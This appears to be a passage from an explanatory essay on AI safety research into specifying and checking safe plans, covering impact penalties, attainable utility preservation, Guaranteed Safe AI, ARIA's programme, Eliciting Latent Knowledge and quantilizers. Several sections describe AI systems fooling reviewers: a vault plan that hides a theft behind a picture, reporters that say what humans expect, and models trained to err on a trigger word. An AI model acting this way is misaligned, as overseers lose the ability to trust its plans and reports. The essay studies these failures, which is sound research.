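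The device also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can press it. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all the values by which the owner would judge the result. In a note added in May 2024, he says the story is about how complicated those values are, and that he isn't claiming an advanced AI would fail to understand them.

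Distance would work reasonably well for comparing fire crews, since every crew tries to bring people out alive. It fails here because the pump searches every possible future. But the story doesn't show that a safe wish must include everything people value. Requiring the mother to be alive and uninjured an hour later would rule out both of her deaths. Some other losses Yudkowsky lists, such as the death of the family dog, are much smaller. The harder problem is that the pump might save her by killing other people. The owner would need to add their lives to the wish as well, and it isn't obvious where the list would end.

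### Billions of facts about the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, avoid listing harms by limiting how much the AI changes anything. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. The task score has an upper limit, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an even more enormous score.

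Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the world in which the AI is on with the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning it on. The two worlds always differ in the positions of their atoms, so they group worlds by the values of many coarse variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. They expect to need millions or even billions of these variables to constrain a superintelligent AI, because they think it couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

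With so many variables, the designers don't have to know which ones matter. Cancelling maintenance at the fleet of plants would show up in wages and orders for spare parts, even if nobody had heard of fragile plants. The definitions can also be loose, because each variable only has to help tell worlds apart. But in this design the AI has to predict all of them. The model behind the penalty is therefore as detailed as the planner's own, and people have to trust the planner's estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein say it is an unsolved problem what happens if the AI modifies the part of itself that makes these estimates.

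It also matters how the penalty combines the variables. One option they suggest is the largest change in the probability of any single combination of values:

R = max over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no variables, and without the AI each is an independent coin toss. If the AI takes control of 90 of them, 1,024 equally likely combinations remain, each with a probability of about 0.001. The penalty is then also about 0.001, out of a possible 1. Adding up the changes in probability over all combinations and halving the total corrects the penalty to almost 1. But an AI that controls a single trivial variable then gets a penalty of 0.5. To tell trivial changes from serious ones, the designers would have to weight the variables by importance, which is the judgement they had hoped to avoid.

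The main objection to penalizing impact is that people want AI systems to have an impact. Designers could start with a very large μ, the weight on the impact penalty, and reduce it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. For some tasks there may be no safe setting, because news that the AI had acted could itself change economic policy or the development of AI.

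One proposal would exempt the AI's intended effect from the penalty on impact. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is off, a stock is recommended at random. The random recommendation has a one in a thousand chance of being the best stock. The designers let the AI recommend the best stock, but require the rest of the world to look as it would have if the random choice had happened to be the best. In another example, two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each acts as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss, so each expects its own answer to have little impact. These are thought experiments, and the second fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

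### The ability to pursue some other goal

Attainable utility preservation tracks something about the agent instead of the world, namely how well it could still achieve a goal other than its own. An agent that breaks a factory's equipment can do less afterwards, whatever it wants to do. Penalising changes in its ability to pursue an arbitrary goal may therefore protect the equipment, even if nobody thought to mention it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent this reward for taking action a in state s:

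R(s, a) − (λ/n) × sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

R is the reward for the task, n is the number of extra goals and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for extra goal i if it first took action a in state s. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue the extra goals, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring money or access that would help with them.

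Actions that are easy to undo cost little. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the most it can collect for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

With the discount factor γ of 0.97 used in the experiments, the limit is 1 for one step and 4.7 for five steps, out of a possible 33. The agent therefore receives only a small penalty for moving a crate, but may receive a larger one for wedging it permanently into a corner.

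The experimenters tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had said that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. The agent earns its reward by creating grey cells or removing red ones. The experimenters measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which the reward ignores.

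Turner and colleagues trained a neural network to compress pictures of the game, collected during random exploration, into a single number. They used one extra goal, which was to make that number large, and didn't choose it to be helpful. The table compares their agent with one trained without any penalty.

| Task | Side effects relative to the unpenalised agent | Task reward relative to the unpenalised agent |
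|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

With a simpler penalty, which counted how many cells differed from their starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changes regardless of what the agent does, it usually earned no reward.

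These results are encouraging, because the designers gave the agent no information about green cells. But Turner and colleagues evaluated their agents in the same environments used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. They also don't know why one extra goal worked better than four or eight. They suspect that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually makes most others harder too. In 2022 Turner, Aseem Saxena and Tadepalli formally justified this kind of penalty for an agent that learns its true objective only later, but they tested it in just two small grid worlds.

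The tracked quantity is a single number, but the agent took a million steps of practice to learn to estimate it. Practising a one-off plan for a power grid a million times would require a detailed simulator. The method can also miss harm that leaves the agent's own options unchanged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not reflect effects far from the agent. For example, a planner that cancelled maintenance across the fleet could still do almost everything it could do before, at least until plants began to fail.

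### Short rules that need long models

In the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the reviewer writes down the model and the rule separately. A world model predicts what the AI's outputs will cause, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The tracked variables are those in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide, from no specification, through hand-written rules for a few properties, to a complete description of everything people might want in any context, which Yudkowsky's safe wish would need.

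A short specification may still need a very detailed world model. "The program sends at most 100 messages a day" is a rule about outputs, so a verifier can check it without any model of the world. "The plan causes at most ten deaths" is just as short, but checking it takes a model that covers every way the plan could kill someone. When the city of Flint, Michigan, changed its water source in 2014, the new water corroded old pipes and released lead into homes. A model of only the water leaving the treatment plant would not have predicted this. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

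They also rank world models. A black-box simulator trained on data comes near the bottom, a causal model that experts have fully audited comes higher, and a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics comes higher still. One system can combine them, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it affects. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

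(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step is an hour and ε is one in a million, this gives 99.1% for a year. If ε is one in a thousand, it gives about 0.02%, which is too low to be a useful guarantee. Engineers might be able to estimate ε for an aircraft's controls, but it is hard to see how anyone would estimate it for a city.

Critics doubt that such guarantees can cover the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is always about a model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions of a complex physical system completely enough for the proof to apply to the real system. He also thinks the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complicated to model in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is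 toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and including the remaining uncertainty in the model. The guarantee would then reflect that uncertainty, but it might be too weak to justify approving anything.

Learned world models might help if people could measure how wrong they are. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work in which researchers trained models whose simplification error can be measured. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use. Errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

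The largest attempt to build such a system, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has moved away from plans for the open world. The programme had £59 million of backing, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning work. ARIA (2025) reported in November that this plan ended after Davidad, then the programme's director, told colleagues he would more likely than not select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

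Ammann took over as director in 2026, and the programme is now expected to concentrate first on cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because of the progress of frontier models, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for the physical world are impossible. But it means most of the programme's new evidence will come from software and chips, where verification was already strongest.

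### Asking the planner's own model

Dalrymple and colleagues mention that one could avoid modelling every effect of advice by requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. It is then difficult to find out what a system believes when nobody can read its internal workings. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

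In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the owners choose a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI's model must in some sense represent the theft and the picture, but the owners see only the video.

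Christiano and colleagues propose training a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" This question has one variable with two values, and the details about locks, thieves and cameras stay in the model. For the fleet of plants, a reviewer could use a reporter to find out what share will be fragile in a year. The reviewer would have to think of that question but wouldn't need to know how maintenance affects the plants.

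The main objection is that training may produce the wrong reporter. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. On those cases, a reporter that translates what the model represents about the diamond and one that predicts what a person watching the video would say would both do well. They disagree only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters most. Training may even favour the predictor. If people label 10,000 cases and the video misleads them in 20, the translator appears to make 20 mistakes, while the predictor appears to make none.

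Christiano and colleagues considered many training methods that might favour the translator, and for each they described a possible model on which it would fail. In early 2022, ARC held a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded prizes for 32 of them, but none solved the problem in the worst case. ARC wanted a method that works whatever the model's internal workings, so a method that fails in the worst case could still work on the models developers actually train.

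Experiments with language models have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They fitted simple statistical tests, called probes, to the models' internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. However, the experimenters knew the right answers and had created the errors themselves, and a reviewer judging a real AI system's plan would have neither advantage on the questions that matter most.

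### Choosing among ordinary plans

Quantilizers track how ordinary a plan is instead of predicting harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. The designer starts with a distribution of plans, such as the plans people would usually make, each weighted by how likely a person is to choose it. A q-quantilizer ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best.

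Picking at random from the top tenth makes each plan at most ten times as likely as it was before. The expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold, even if nobody has written down what counts as harm:

expected harm under a q-quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the original distribution.

For example, if an ordinary plan causes £1,000 of damage on average, a plan picked from the top tenth causes at most £10,000 on average.

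The earlier example with three answers shows the method's benefit. Answer C had the highest score but the lowest quality, and the system ordinarily gave it only 2% of the time. Answer A had the highest quality and the second-highest score.

| How the system chooses | How often it gives C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| As it ordinarily does | 2% | 0.74 |
| At random from the top half | 4% | 0.88 |
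| At random from the top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| At random from the top hundredth | 100% | 0.40 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection does better here than both ordinary behaviour and maximisation. But the designer has to choose q without seeing the last column, and choosing too small a q eliminates the whole benefit.

The guarantee also depends on the original distribution. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to penalise some failures, but not those they often commit themselves. That assumption may be too generous. If managers who are short of money cancel maintenance in 2% of their plans, and nobody penalises it, those plans could fill the top hundredth. MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly when decisions repeat. If a disaster requires six unlikely choices in a row, and the system picks each one from the top tenth, the disaster can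 become up to a million times as likely.

Nobody can tell from a single plan whether the system drew it fairly at random or searched for it, so a reviewer would have to control how the system picks plans. A quantilizer gives up the plans that nobody would ordinarily think of, as does a planner that searches near familiar behaviour.

### Is judging a plan easier than producing it?

The Outcome Pump never shows its owner a plan. If it had proposed blowing up the gas main, the owner would have refused, even without having listed explosions as something to avoid. So someone who reviews plans may be much safer than someone with the same values who makes a wish, because recognising a bad plan takes less foresight than ruling out every bad plan in advance.

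Christiano defends a general version of this point in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development, and that Yudkowsky is overconfident in denying that people could check an AI's most important proposals. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an advanced AI's output passes through a huge and partly unknown world before it has its effects, so people can't tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good.

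Each argument fits some plans better than others. Anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 faster than they can find the two factors, and a clever author can't make a wrong answer pass. A proof checker gives the same protection for much harder problems. With the drug flecainide, however, doctors could see within days that it was suppressing extra heartbeats, but it took a trial with hundreds of patients to show that it was killing people. The only reliable check there was to carry out the plan on a smaller scale and count the deaths.

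Judging fails in Christiano's own diamond vault example because the video looks right to everyone who watches it. So he and Yudkowsky agree that some plans can fool a reviewer, but they disagree about whether people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, can check enough of the valuable plans. A reviewer who approves only checkable plans could accept a chip design that comes with a proof, or a drug that is ready for a small trial. If Yudkowsky is right, that reviewer would have to reject every plan powerful enough to protect the world from a dangerous AI built by someone else.
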